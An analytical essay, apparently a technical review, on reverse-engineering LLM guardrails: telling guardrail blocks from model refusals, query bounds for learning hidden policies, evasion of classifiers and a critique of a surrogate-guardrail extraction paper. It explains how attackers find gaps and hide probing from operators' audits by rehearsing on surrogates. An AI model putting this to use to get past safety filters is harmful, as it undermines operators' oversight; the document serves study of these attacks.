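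They found blocking at three points: when the user sends a question, when the service searches the web, and when it returns the answer. In repeated tests, the input checks blocked the same questions very consistently, but the output checks were much less consistent. One plausible reason is that the model words its answer differently each time, so the output check evaluates different text.

The replies on the screen were not enough to establish this, because some services generated part or all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message. Ablove and colleagues therefore also recorded the data that the services sent to their computer, which sometimes included nearly complete answers that the browser no longer displayed. In these cases an outsider sees both the draft y and the final reply z. The draft shows that the model answered, so something outside the model must have blocked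 the answer.

In Yao and colleagues' threat model, the adversary sees only the final reply. But users can potentially inspect what a service sends to their computers, so an outsider may see more than that, depending on the service. If the service checks a draft before sending any of it, there is nothing extra to find.

### What subjects it covers

An attacker who knows which subjects a guardrail covers can work out which requests it leaves to the model. Hackett and Garraghan compared a system's behaviour on their three sets of malicious prompts to see which ones triggered the guardrail. The results broadly matched what the vendors say their products detect. One exception was a product sold as a prompt injection detector that also reacted weakly to jailbreaks, which is unsurprising because the two kinds of text overlap.

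These categories are very broad. Learning that the bank's guardrail detects toxic content doesn't reveal whether it also blocks questions about share funds. An attacker who has identified a commercial product may find the same categories with less effort in its public documentation, but that won't include the topics the bank added.

Ten prompts per category may also misrepresent how well a guardrail covers a subject, because guardrails react to wording as well as content. Karne worded each of the 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing its aim. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. Someone testing it would therefore overestimate its coverage with only blunt requests and underestimate it with only indirect ones. The protected model also answered fewer of the blunt requests (12, compared with 340 of the indirect ones),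 so a rise in refusals as the wording gets blunter doesn't show whether the guardrail or the model is responsible.

The form of a request also affects what an outsider can learn. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, two text-only guardrails blocked 100 and 81 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but none of the same requests sent as images. They also let through every harmless image. The guardrails never received the images, so these results revealed nothing about which subjects they cover. An outsider who sees only the replies can't tell whether a guardrail allowed a request or never received it.

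Narrow rules can be easier to find by accident than through a systematic search. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off a conversation when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". According to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, OpenAI soon fixed this, but several other names still produced an error. Users needed no special access to discover exactly what the system blocked, but working out why was much harder.

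### What the rules say

An attacker who knows the bank's rules can predict its decisions on requests nobody has tried yet. With only a list of past blocks, the attacker would first have to infer the right rules, and several sets of rules may fit the list.

There are several competing explanations for the blocked names, and a report in the AI Incident Database describes tests of two of them. Two of the names belonged to professors whose work is cited in the *New York Times* copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but ChatGPT wrote the names of other authors cited there. It also wrote the name of a man who had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023. These results count against a rule that blocks everyone cited in the lawsuit, and against one that blocks everyone who has sued for defamation.

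Other explanations were harder to exclude. Participants in *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, an online discussion, suggested that the people concerned had asked OpenAI to erase their data under European law. One participant proposed that there was no filter and that the names were "glitch tokens", pieces of text that a model handles badly because of how it splits words. The journalist Benj Edwards attributed the blocks to a filter that OpenAI introduced in April 2023 after a defamation settlement. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this speculation, which Edwards denied. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged "David Mayer". If so, even someone who knew the intended rule would not have predicted that block.

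The same problem arises with the bank's rules against giving investment advice and promising loan approval. Suppose an outsider has seen how the guardrail handles the first three requests below. The two rules would explain the results, but so would a single broader rule against personal financial recommendations and predictions, or a word filter that blocks any message containing "share fund" or "loan".

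| Request | The bank's two rules | One broader rule | Word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I move my savings into a share fund? | Block | Block | Block |
| Will you approve my loan if I apply today? | Block | Block | Block |
| When does the branch close? | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| What is a share fund? | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Should I pay off my overdraft or my credit card first? | Allow | Block | Allow |

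The fourth request would rule out the word filter and the fifth the broader rule. More queries narrow the choice, but they narrow it only where the outsider thinks to look. In general, two rule sets R and R′ fit the same evidence if they lead to the same decision on every request in the set T that the outsider has tried:

v(x; R) = v(x; R′) for every x in T

Here v(x; R) is the decision on request x under the rules R. The two sets may still disagree about any request outside T.

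Some details of the guardrail would stay hidden even if the outsider could try every possible request. Suppose the bank added a rule against recommending particular funds. Any request that breaks this rule also breaks the rule against investment advice, and breaking either rule produces the same blocked message. The bank's replies would be identical with and without the new rule, so no number of queries could reveal it.

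How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the adversary wants. An attacker doesn't need the bank's wording if another set of rules predicts the same decisions on the requests they plan to send. But those requests are usually new, and the competing rule sets are most likely to give different decisions on requests nobody has tried. The uncertainty matters less to someone building a similar product, since a rule set that handles ordinary customers' questions the same way may be good enough.

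Yao and colleagues claim that an adversary can approximate a guardrail's policies with high fidelity and modest resources. But all three columns of the table are identical for the first three requests, so a surrogate can have high fidelity on the tested requests without revealing which rules the operator wrote.

### Laboratory systems and commercial ones

Yang and colleagues, like Hackett and Garraghan, could calculate how often they were right because they had installed the guardrails themselves. An outsider studying the bank has no known answers to check their conclusions against. Ablove and colleagues had the same difficulty because they studied live services. When a service sent the blocked text to their computer, they had direct evidence of an output block. Otherwise, they had to infer what had happened.

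Systems that researchers control are also simpler than deployed systems can be. Hackett and Garraghan's 162 systems each paired one guardrail with one of six ways of returning a block. Their method recovered all six, but it might not recognise a seventh, or a block that an operator had worded to match the model's own refusals. Yang and colleagues' mixed systems had at most two guardrails. A bank might combine a word filter, a topic filter and a trained classifier that all return the same blocked message, and rent a model whose vendor also filters requests.

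Nobody was trying to stop the experimenters, either. Of the 40 prompts in each of Hackett and Garraghan's runs, 30 were malicious, and an operator who audits queries might close an adversary's account before the run ended. The tests measure what an adversary can learn from a complete set of replies, but not how likely the adversary is to get one.

Commercial systems also change. Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 measurements on different days with the same settings, and the rate of successful attacks varied by up to 10 percentage points, with a median of 2. One hosted model went out of service before they finished their comparison. Hackett and Garraghan advise testers to repeat their reconnaissance whenever a model, guardrail or application changes. An attacker would have to do the same, usually without knowing that anything had changed.

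## How many queries it takes to learn a hidden policy

An operator can cut off a client it suspects, so an outsider may be able to make only a limited number of queries. Theoretical results give lower bounds on how many queries it takes to learn a policy or copy a classifier, and for some artificial cases the number is enormous. But most of these bounds apply to an adversary who wants the whole policy or an exact copy, and an attacker may need to get only one forbidden request through.

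### Counting verdicts

Suppose an outsider has a list of 20 rules that the bank might use and wants to know which of them are switched on. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible policies. Each verdict is either "allow" or "block", so q verdicts can come out in at most 2^q ways. If there are fewer ways than policies, at least two policies produce the same verdicts, and the outsider can't tell them apart. To distinguish N policies, the outsider therefore needs

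q ≥ log₂ N

verdicts, which is 20 for the bank. In the language of information theory, a yes/no verdict carries at most one bit. Choosing each request in light of the earlier verdicts doesn't lower the limit. Twenty verdicts are also enough if the outsider has, for each rule, a request that would break that rule and no other.

More detailed replies lower the minimum number of queries. If the bank displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, each reply would have 101 possible values. Three scores have 101³ = 1,030,301 possible sequences, slightly fewer than the number of policies, so the minimum is four queries. Four would suffice only if every combination of rules produced a different sequence of scores, which is unlikely.

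When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues copied two image classifiers, the copies' fidelity was lower if the classifiers returned only the most likely label instead of full probability scores. It fell from 80.2% to 72.4% for the first classifier and from 64.9% to 34.6% for the second. The second classifier sorted images into 100 classes, so each of its full replies contained 100 probabilities. A guardrail's score for "block" is a single number, so hiding it may hinder an adversary less.

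### Why real policies take more queries

A verdict carries a full bit only if the outsider considers both answers equally likely. If the chance of a block is p, the verdict carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. Someone who sends the bank ordinary customers' questions, of which it blocks 4 in 100, gets at most 0.24 bits from each. The minimum then rises from 20 queries to 83.

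Outsiders can also misread verdicts, for example by taking the model's own refusal for a guardrail block. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derived a limit that allows for such noise:

q ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ N − 1) / I

Here ε is the chance of error that the outsider will accept, and I is the number of bits that each reply reveals about the policy. For the bank's 2²⁰ policies and a 5% chance of error, the numerator is 18. If the outsider misreads 11% of verdicts at random, I is at most about half a bit, so the minimum doubles from 18 queries to 36. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments on seven language models, the number of queries that adaptive attacks needed was roughly inversely proportional to how much each reply revealed.

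Overlapping rules make blocks less informative. Suppose a request would break any of three rules, and the outsider thinks each is as likely to be on as off. If the request passes, all three are off, and the outsider gains three bits. If the bank blocks it, seven of the eight combinations remain possible, and the outsider gains only 0.19 bits. To tell the three rules apart, the outsider then needs requests that break one without breaking the others.

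The number of queries increases most when an outsider doesn't know which rules to look for. If the bank's 20 rules could be any 20 from a list of 1,000, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible policies, and the minimum is 138 verdicts. Testing the listed rules one by one would take 1,000. Both figures assume that the list contains all of the bank's rules. An outsider can't discover a rule they have never thought of and never trigger.

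### Rules that rarely fire

An outsider without a list might send many varied requests and see what the bank blocks. If a rule fires on a share p of such requests, the chance that n of them trigger it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a rule fires on 1 request in 10,000, then 10,000 random queries have a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. Raising that to 95% takes about 30,000 queries. If a policy had 20 rules this rare and they fired independently, 10,000 queries would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering all of them. A 95% chance of triggering them all would take about 60,000 queries.

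An outsider can trigger a rule without discovering it. If the bank blocks 4 of every 100 requests, 10,000 queries produce about 400 copies of the same blocked message, and on average only one comes from the rare rule. To discover that rule, the outsider would have to notice that the more common rules don't explain that one block.

These figures apply to a blind search. An outsider who suspects that the bank blocks questions about a particular lawsuit can check with a handful of requests. A surrogate that lacks the rare rule loses only 0.01 percentage points of fidelity on ordinary traffic. A thief who wants a useful filter can ignore that gap, but it matters to an attacker whose planned request falls under the rule.

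### Networks that resist exact copying

Counting gives only a minimum number of queries, and the true number can be far higher. Jagielski and colleagues proved this by constructing a family of small neural networks. Each network returns zero except on inputs inside a small box, whose position is secret. The position depends on k features of the input, such as pixels, and each feature has p possible values, so there are pᵏ possible positions. A query that misses the box returns zero and rules out at most one position. In the worst case, an exact copy takes about pᵏ queries, even when the network returns its raw numerical outputs.

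The networks have two layers and are 3k neurons wide, so the number of queries grows exponentially with width. With k = 3 and pixels that take 256 values, a network nine neurons wide can require 16.8 million queries. The counting limit for the same network is 24 queries if each answer is yes or no. Reaching that limit would require queries that split the remaining candidates in half, but almost every query here removes just one.

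A text filter that blocks one secret phrase is similar because nearly every request passes and reveals little. However, the proof doesn't carry over directly, because a single request can contain many phrases, so one pass may rule out many candidates. The proof also concerns functional equivalence, which requires a copy to match the original on every input, whereas a copy that lacks the secret phrase would still agree with the original on almost everything customers write.

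Jagielski and colleagues also showed that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who has both sets of weights. This means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof uses two networks that give different outputs only if some selection from a list of numbers adds up to a chosen target, and finding such a selection is a well-known hard problem.

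It is difficult to be certain that a surrogate matches the bank's guardrail on every input, but an adversary can settle for an estimate. If the two agree on all of 3,000 random requests, the adversary can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of requests of that kind. The surrogate could still be missing several rules that each fire on 1 request in 10,000.

A third result, which Jagielski and colleagues took from *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019), concerns copies made by training. It covers learning methods that use the data only through noisy averages, including gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. For deep networks with random weights, these methods need exponentially more queries as depth increases to do even noticeably better than guessing. The original proof applied to neurons that output only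 one of two values, and *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extended it to more general types of neuron.

Random networks are hard to learn because each layer makes the internal representations of two different inputs less alike. After many layers they are almost unrelated, so the answer to one query is little help in predicting the next. A guardrail, by contrast, is trained to treat two ways of asking for investment advice alike, and an adversary who starts from an existing language model can already recognise them as similar. The theorem therefore gives the bank little protection.

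Exact extraction can also succeed when the victim model is simple and its replies are detailed. Jagielski and colleagues copied a two-layer network with 12,500 parameters using about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images. They did not have a version of the method for deeper networks. The method also needs the network's raw outputs at high numerical precision, which a blocked message does not contain.

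### What trained copies get wrong

For a text guardrail, an adversary would more likely train a surrogate on examples of its decisions. Such a copy can disagree with the victim even when the adversary knows how the victim was trained. In the clothing experiment, Jagielski and colleagues gave the copies the same training data, starting weights and order of examples. Agreement on ordinary test images was still only 93.7%, because the graphics processors' calculations varied slightly between runs. On adversarial examples, agreement was 73.6%.

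The disagreements were mostly on unusual images. By some measures of how typical an image is of its class, nearly all of the 90 trained models agreed on the most typical half. If guardrails behave the same way, a surrogate will be most reliable on plain requests such as "Which shares should I buy?" and least reliable on the borderline ones that an attacker most wants to predict.

An attack can do better than the clothing result. On photographs of house numbers, Jagielski and colleagues reached 96.4% fidelity with 250 queries and 97.6% with 4,000. Their adversary had all 73,257 of the victim's training images, without labels, and used a training method that also learns from unlabelled data. An outsider is unlikely to have the bank's training data, but public collections of harmful and harmless requests might partly replace it.

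The number of queries needed can therefore range from a few hundred in one setting to millions in another. The low figures are for a copy that agrees with the original on typical inputs, which have a lot in common, and the high figures are for one that agrees on every possible input. The low figures are more relevant to guardrails, because neither a thief nor an attacker needs a copy that is right about every string of text.

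### An attacker who needs one gap

The main objection to taking comfort from the difficulty of extraction is that an attacker can get past a filter without learning its whole policy. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), which predates these theorems, studied a spammer who only needs to find one email that the filter accepts and that still sells the product.

They defined the task in terms of cost. Let a(x) be the cost to the attacker of sending request x instead of the ideal one, for example the number of words changed. If v(x) is the guardrail's decision, the minimal adversarial cost is

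MAC = min a(x), over all x with v(x) = allow

The attacker can submit any request and see the verdict, and starts with one request that the classifier blocks and one that it allows. Lowd and Meek called the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of classifiers is "ACRE learnable" if some algorithm always finds an allowed request with the smallest possible change from the one the attacker wants to send. The number of queries must grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting requests. The family is "ACRE k-learnable" if the algorithm instead always finds an allowed request with at most k times the smallest possible change. If that smallest change is four words, an algorithm with k = 2 has to find an allowed request with at most eight changed words.

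Lowd and Meek proved two results for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and block the input if the total exceeds a threshold. When features can take any numerical value, the attacker can find an input that gets through with a total change as close to the minimum as desired. When each feature is either present or absent, like a word in an email, and every change counts equally, the attacker can find one that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

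For the second kind of classifier, they also proved that deciding whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as any NP problem. Fully reverse-engineering a classifier can therefore be intractable even when an attacker can evade it with a manageable number of queries.

Some classifiers are less vulnerable. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts only two inputs. If attackers know only the one that suits them less, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exhaustive search. A bank could come close to this by limiting its assistant to a short list of approved questions, but the assistant would then be of little use for anything else.

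A polynomial number of queries can still be large. Lowd and Meek tested their method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. When the simulated spammer could choose from 1,000 common words, the median successful run took about 25,000 queries against one filter and 10,000 against the other. Across all their settings, more than half of the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum cost, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. But 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other failed at the start because the spammer found no single feature that changed the verdict.

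Much of that effort went into finding a message that suited the attacker well. An attacker who will accept any gap may need far fewer queries. In the earlier example, the bank's guardrail let through 10 of 40 forbidden requests. Someone trying such requests at random would find a gap after about four attempts on average, fewer than the 20 verdicts needed to identify the policy. The gap is useful only if the model then complies and the reply gets past the output check.

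### How far the result extends

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to a wider family that includes linear classifiers. In this family, either the blocked inputs or the allowed ones form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two members stays inside the set. The paper showed that an attacker can use polynomially many queries to find an allowed input nearly as close as possible to the one they want to send. They can do this without learning where the boundary lies, which can take exponentially many queries.

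Their positive result depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change to the input. Suppose there are 100 features, the blocked set is convex, and the attacker wants a change that avoids the block and is at most twice the minimum size needed. If size is the sum of the changes to each feature, and the attacker's initial upper and lower estimates of the minimum differ by a factor of 65,536, the basic method needs at most 800 queries. If size is straight-line distance, every method needs at least 1.3 million queries in the worst case.

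*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes later work showing that an adversary can efficiently reverse-engineer any classifier they can efficiently learn. If the classifier makes some decisions at random, the adversary's success depends on how the defender randomises them.

None of these proofs guarantees how many queries an attacker would need against a modern text guardrail. Lowd and Meek assumed that the attacker knows the features, such as the words a spam filter counts, and in both papers the attacker can query any combination of them. A guardrail built on a language model turns text into thousands of internal numbers that the attacker can't see or set directly. Nelson and colleagues list this among the obstacles a real adversary would face, along with noisy or partly hidden replies. There is also no reason to expect the requests that such a guardrail blocks to form a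 convex set. The distinction between finding one gap and learning the whole boundary still applies, however.

### Which motive each result concerns

The counting limits and the figures for rare rules apply to reconnaissance in Yao and colleagues' sense, when the adversary wants the rules themselves, and to a rival who wants to write a competing guardrail around the bank's 20 rules. They don't protect the bank from an attacker interested in only one subject, who can ignore the other 19 rules.

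The theorems on exact copying mostly concern thefts that few thieves need to commit, since a useful product doesn't have to match the original on unusual inputs. Errors in a trained copy are a bigger problem for an attacker who plans to rehearse attacks on it than for a thief who wants a product.

Lowd and Meek's result applies to attacks but hardly to stealing, because a single allowed request is worthless as a product. It also makes it doubtful that an attacker needs reconnaissance or a surrogate, since testing requests directly against the bank may be enough. But the bank can see every direct test, and Nelson and colleagues note that starting the search from the request the attacker wants to send makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer. Rehearsing on a surrogate hides these attempts, but the attacker must still send queries to the bank to train it.

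## The surrogate guardrail: what the 2025 experiment showed

Yao and colleagues trained surrogates on the replies of three commercial services: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees, which almost anyone could afford. It is less clear that the surrogates copied the guardrails, because most of the tests don't compare the surrogate's decisions with the guardrail's, and the feedback used in training came from the whole system, not just the guardrail.

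Their work builds on Yang and colleagues' method for identifying guardrails. Their claim to have done the first study of its kind applies only to language models. Earlier in 2025, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper had reverse-engineered the safety filters of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, in *Exposing the Guardrails*.

### How they trained the surrogate

The surrogate began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues trained and tested it on two existing datasets. The jailbreak dataset provided 3,600 prompts for training and 400 for testing, and the prompt injection dataset provided 4,200 and 800.

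The researchers trained the surrogate in two ways. In the supervised version, it learned to reproduce the victim's safe replies. In the reinforcement learning version, it wrote its own replies, the victim system rated them, and training favoured the kinds of reply that were rated highly. The method also focused on prompts where the surrogate and the victim differed most.

For comparison, they adapted two older extraction methods to both kinds of training. The first, data-free model extraction, has the copy generate its own queries. The second, Knockoff, takes its queries from existing data.

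The $85 doesn't include the four graphics processors used in the experiments or anyone's time. The paper doesn't report how many queries the money bought. An operator who audits traffic would have to notice the attack from its queries, so we can't tell from the price alone whether an adversary could finish first.

### Whose behaviour the surrogate learned

The surrogate in this experiment starts from the request x, so it imitates the model f and the guardrail g together (in the notation of the first section). A copy of the guardrail alone would start from the model's draft y and turn it into the visible reply z.

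The ratings make it even harder to isolate the guardrail. Yao and colleagues had the victim system rate each of the surrogate's replies from 0 to 6, partly on how closely it resembled the reply the system would have given. The underlying model produces these ratings, and a guardrail is unlikely to change them, although it might block a rating request that contains harmful text. An adversary could follow the same procedure with a service that has no guardrail and still get ratings to train on.

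This could go wrong with the bank's assistant. The model itself doesn't refuse to discuss share funds, so it might rate helpful investment advice highly. If the bank's input check let the rating request through, the surrogate would learn to give the advice that the bank's guardrail blocks.

Yao and colleagues count safety alignment as a guardrail, so by their definition the surrogate did learn from one. But the experiment can't show that it learned anything from the separate component in their threat model. Zhang and colleagues mention the paper as one of several that model two components but report results only for the system as a whole.

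The experimenters couldn't have used Hackett and Garraghan's method for telling guardrail blocks from model refusals, which was published eight months later. As a simpler check, they could have put a known guardrail in front of an open model, trained one surrogate with the guardrail on and another with it off, and compared the two.

### What the 0.92 measures

Yao and colleagues measured the "rule matching rate" with single-choice questions about values, covering nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. The score appears to reflect how well the surrogate's answers match the victim's, not the share of the operator's policy rules that the surrogate recovered, as the name might suggest. Nobody compared the surrogate with the operators' written rules, which are secret.

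Agreement on ethical questions is weak evidence of agreement on rules such as the bank's. Two assistants could answer every question about honesty or fairness the same way even if one had to follow the bank's 20 rules and the other had none. The questions also contain no requests for forbidden content, so a guardrail may never act while the victim answers them.

The 0.92 figure is probably an F1 score. For surrogates trained on the jailbreak data, the paper reports F1 scores from 0.9297 for DeepSeek to 0.9505 for ChatGPT, but reports only that accuracy "exceeds 0.90".

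A bigger problem is that the paper doesn't report how the untrained Llama model answered the same questions. Language models learn from similar text, and their makers want them to express broadly similar values, so Llama's answers may have matched ChatGPT's on most of the questions before training. The training taught Llama a great deal if the untrained model scored 0.50, but almost nothing if it scored 0.90. Surrogates trained on the injection data did about as well as those trained on the jailbreak data, with an F1 score of 0.9458 for Qwen3. That could mean both datasets taught the surrogate the victim's values, or that neither changed its answers much.

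### Less toxic is not the same as more faithful

In a second set of tests, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma (Google's guardrail model) and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored how harmful the replies were. The table gives the scores from two of these models for the victims and for the surrogates trained by reinforcement learning. A higher score means more toxic replies.

| Test data | Victim service | Llama Guard: victim | Llama Guard: surrogate | GPT-4o: victim | GPT-4o: surrogate |
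|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.170 | 0.375 |
| Jailbreak | DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.450 | 0.480 |
| Jailbreak | Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.390 | 0.520 |
| Injection | ChatGPT | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.528 | 0.470 |
| Injection | DeepSeek | 0.151 | 0.239 | 0.490 | 0.473 |
| Injection | Qwen3 | 0.213 | 0.253 | 0.570 | 0.560 |

On the jailbreak data, every surrogate was more toxic than its victim. The difference was largest for ChatGPT, where Llama Guard scored the surrogate eight times as high as the victim.

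On the injection data, GPT-4o scored all three surrogates as less toxic than their victims. Yao and colleagues treat a lower score as better throughout, and they cite the ChatGPT surrogate's 0.470 as a success because no other method scored as low. But ChatGPT itself scored 0.528, so the surrogate was stricter than the system it was supposed to imitate. Knockoff with reinforcement learning scored 0.543, which is closer to ChatGPT's score. A surrogate that refused every request would probably have had the lowest toxicity score of all, but an adversary couldn't use it to learn what ChatGPT allows.

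The two judges also give opposite results on whether the ChatGPT surrogate was too strict or too lax. Llama Guard scored it as more toxic than ChatGPT on the same injection data (0.219 against 0.164).

GPT-4o's scores look like shares of a fixed number of replies, because after rounding, all of its jailbreak scores match whole numbers out of 200 and all of its injection scores match whole numbers out of 400. If so, GPT-4o flagged 211 of ChatGPT's 400 replies and 188 of the surrogate's, a difference that could be due to chance.

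Even identical scores would not show fidelity, because they are averages. Two systems that each give 188 harmful replies may give them to different prompts, as with copy C of the bank's guardrail.

The scores do support the more modest claim that the new method, reinforcement learning, generally produced a safer surrogate than the two older methods. Its surrogate was less toxic than every version of both in 16 of the 18 combinations of victim, dataset and judge. It tied with one version of Knockoff in another and was more toxic than data-free extraction in the last. In some cases it was still much more toxic than the victim. On ChatGPT jailbreaks, with Llama Guard as judge, the best older method scored 0.254, the new one 0.201 and ChatGPT 0.025, so the new method closed less than a quarter of the gap between the best older method and ChatGPT.

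### Classification against labels

The paper's classification results seem to measure how well each surrogate works as a guardrail more than how closely it matches the victim. The surrogates separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with 83.75% to 90% accuracy. That accuracy would measure fidelity only if the "correct" answers were the victim's own verdicts. The paper doesn't say whether they were, but the numbers make it very likely that they were the datasets' labels.

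For the ChatGPT surrogate on jailbreak data, Yao and colleagues report a recall of 0.85, a precision of 0.9444 and an accuracy of 0.90 on 400 prompts. These figures fit a test set with 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts:

- The surrogate caught 170 of the 200 harmful prompts, so recall is 170/200 = 0.85.
- It also flagged 10 harmless prompts, so precision is 170/180 = 0.9444.
- It was right about 170 + 190 = 360 prompts, so accuracy is 360/400 = 0.90.

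The same even split fits the results for all three victims on both datasets, with 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts in the injection test. If the victims' verdicts had been used as the correct labels, the split would have varied unless ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 all blocked exactly half the prompts in each test. That is very unlikely, given how differently GPT-4o scored their replies to jailbreaks. The results therefore measure accuracy against labels that did not come from the victims.

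The surrogate's accuracy scores put only a loose limit on its fidelity to ChatGPT, and calculating that limit requires ChatGPT's own accuracy, which the paper doesn't report. Experiments on copying language models more generally have found that accuracy and fidelity can differ widely. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared six extraction methods with a budget of 1,000 queries each. The copy produced by Model Leeching was nearly the best at solving tasks but had the lowest fidelity to the original model's outputs.

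The classification results also fit poorly with the toxicity scores. If the ChatGPT surrogate caught 170 of the 200 harmful jailbreak prompts, it missed 30. But a GPT-4o score of 0.375 would mean that 75 of the surrogate's replies were scored as harmful. If both tests used the same 200 prompts, at least 45 of those replies were to prompts that the surrogate had classified as harmful. The surrogate may have answered these prompts anyway, or GPT-4o may have flagged harmless replies. It's hard to tell which, because the paper doesn't explain how the experimenters got classifications from a model that writes replies.

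Yao and colleagues also trained surrogates on one dataset and tested them on the other. This shows whether a surrogate trained on jailbreaks can also recognise prompt injections, and vice versa. They describe the results as evidence of "attack transferability", but the experiment doesn't measure transfer from surrogate to victim.

The surrogates did fairly well. On the injection test, the ChatGPT surrogate was 89.75% accurate after training on injection data and 85.62% accurate after training on jailbreak data. Training on jailbreak data instead lowered its accuracy by only about four points, so much of its skill must be general. It may have learned that skill from ChatGPT's feedback, or Llama may have had it already. The untrained model's score would help settle which.

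Results on public datasets can also make a guardrail look better than it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. All did much worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%. Young suspects that the models had been trained on the benchmarks. Llama and the models that judged its replies may also have been trained on some of the prompts in the two datasets.

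### The learning-progress formula

To show how quickly the surrogate approached the victim, Yao and colleagues define a measure called learning progress (LP). With T for the toxicity score and "base" presumably meaning the untrained model, the formula in the paper is

LP = (T_victim − T_base) / (T_surrogate − T_base)

Suppose the untrained model scores 0.60 and the victim 0.20. A surrogate that has covered half the distance scores 0.40, so

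LP = (0.20 − 0.60) / (0.40 − 0.60) = 2

LP would be 4 after only a quarter of the distance. It reaches 1 when the two scores are equal, so it should fall towards 1 as the surrogate improves.

The paper reports the opposite. With ChatGPT as the victim, the injection data and GPT-4o as the judge, LP rose from 0.73 after 120 training iterations to 1.0 after 600. Under the printed formula, an LP of 0.73 means that the surrogate had already overshot the victim, changing 37% more than it needed to. More likely, the paper prints the fraction upside down, and 0.73 means that the surrogate had made 73% of the change it needed.

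Inverting the fraction doesn't explain the final value. With either version of the formula, LP equals 1 only if the surrogate and the victim have the same toxicity score. For this combination of victim, data and judge, the main results give 0.470 for the surrogate and 0.528 for ChatGPT. The paper doesn't report the untrained model's score, but any value between 0 and 1 would put LP below 0.9 or above 1.1, so it couldn't round to 1.0. The LP values may come from a different training run, or the experimenters may have capped them at 1, but the paper mentions neither.

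This matters because the LP of 1.0 is the paper's main evidence that a few hundred iterations can "effectively replicate the victim's moderation strategy". LP improved less with the other two judges, which Yao and colleagues take as a sign that those judges are stricter than the victim system. It could also mean that the surrogate had learned to meet the standards of GPT-4o and ChatGPT, which come from the same company, without becoming much more like ChatGPT by other standards.

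### No later attack and no known replication

Yao and colleagues don't use their surrogates to prepare jailbreaks or prompt injections. The experiments show how the surrogates respond to the attack prompts in the datasets, but not whether a prompt that gets past a surrogate is more likely than any other to get past ChatGPT.

Other researchers could check much of the work, because Yao and colleagues say they have released their code and data. But the paper doesn't name the versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 that it used, so if someone repeated the experiment and got different results, the reason might only be that the services had changed.

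As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the experiment or tested the method on newer commercial systems. Promptfoo's *Guardrail Policy Extraction*, an entry in a database of LLM vulnerabilities, describes the attack and lists the models the paper evaluated, but reports no reproduction of it. *JudgeStealer* (2026) studies the related problem of copying a language model's ability to judge texts and doesn't repeat the experiment. *CorrectGuard*, a recent study of black-box guardrails, used stand-ins for closed products, so it provides no evidence about commercial systems.

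There is also no sign of a revised version. Yao and colleagues posted the only known version on 6 November 2025, with a note that it was under review for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference has since finished its selection (ICLR, 2026). It is unclear whether the paper was accepted, rejected or withdrawn, but Zhang and colleagues still cited it as a preprint in August 2026.

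## What a stolen guardrail is worth, and to whom

Copying a guardrail may cost less than $85 in API fees, but anyone can download a capable one for free, so a stolen guardrail is worth only what it adds to the free ones. It probably adds little for general harms. It may add more where a business has written its own rules, though few people besides that business's competitors would want those rules.

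### What the owner has paid for

A guardrail's owner may have paid for labelled examples, a written policy, thresholds and tuning to the business. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe most of this work in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They collected about 97,000 training prompts from public datasets and separated those whose licences allow commercial use from the rest. They defined seven categories of harm, had Llama Guard 3 label the prompts, and trained small classifiers to reproduce the labels. They also set aside 600 harmless prompts, many of which resemble violations, to measure how often a guardrail blocks innocent users.

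These copies were extracted from a guardrail that its maker releases for free, and they were useful. They matched Llama Guard on adversarial text, although Llama Guard did better on plain prompts. The smallest copy that generates text raised false alarms on 3.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4.8% for Llama Guard.

Thresholds depend on the owner's priorities. The classifiers in this recipe score each category from 0 to 1 and flag a text when a score reaches 0.5, unless the operator changes the threshold. Suppose the score p is a reliable probability that a request breaks a rule. If m is the cost of missing a violation and b the cost of blocking a harmless request, blocking is the cheaper choice when

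p × m > (1 − p) × b, or p > b / (b + m)

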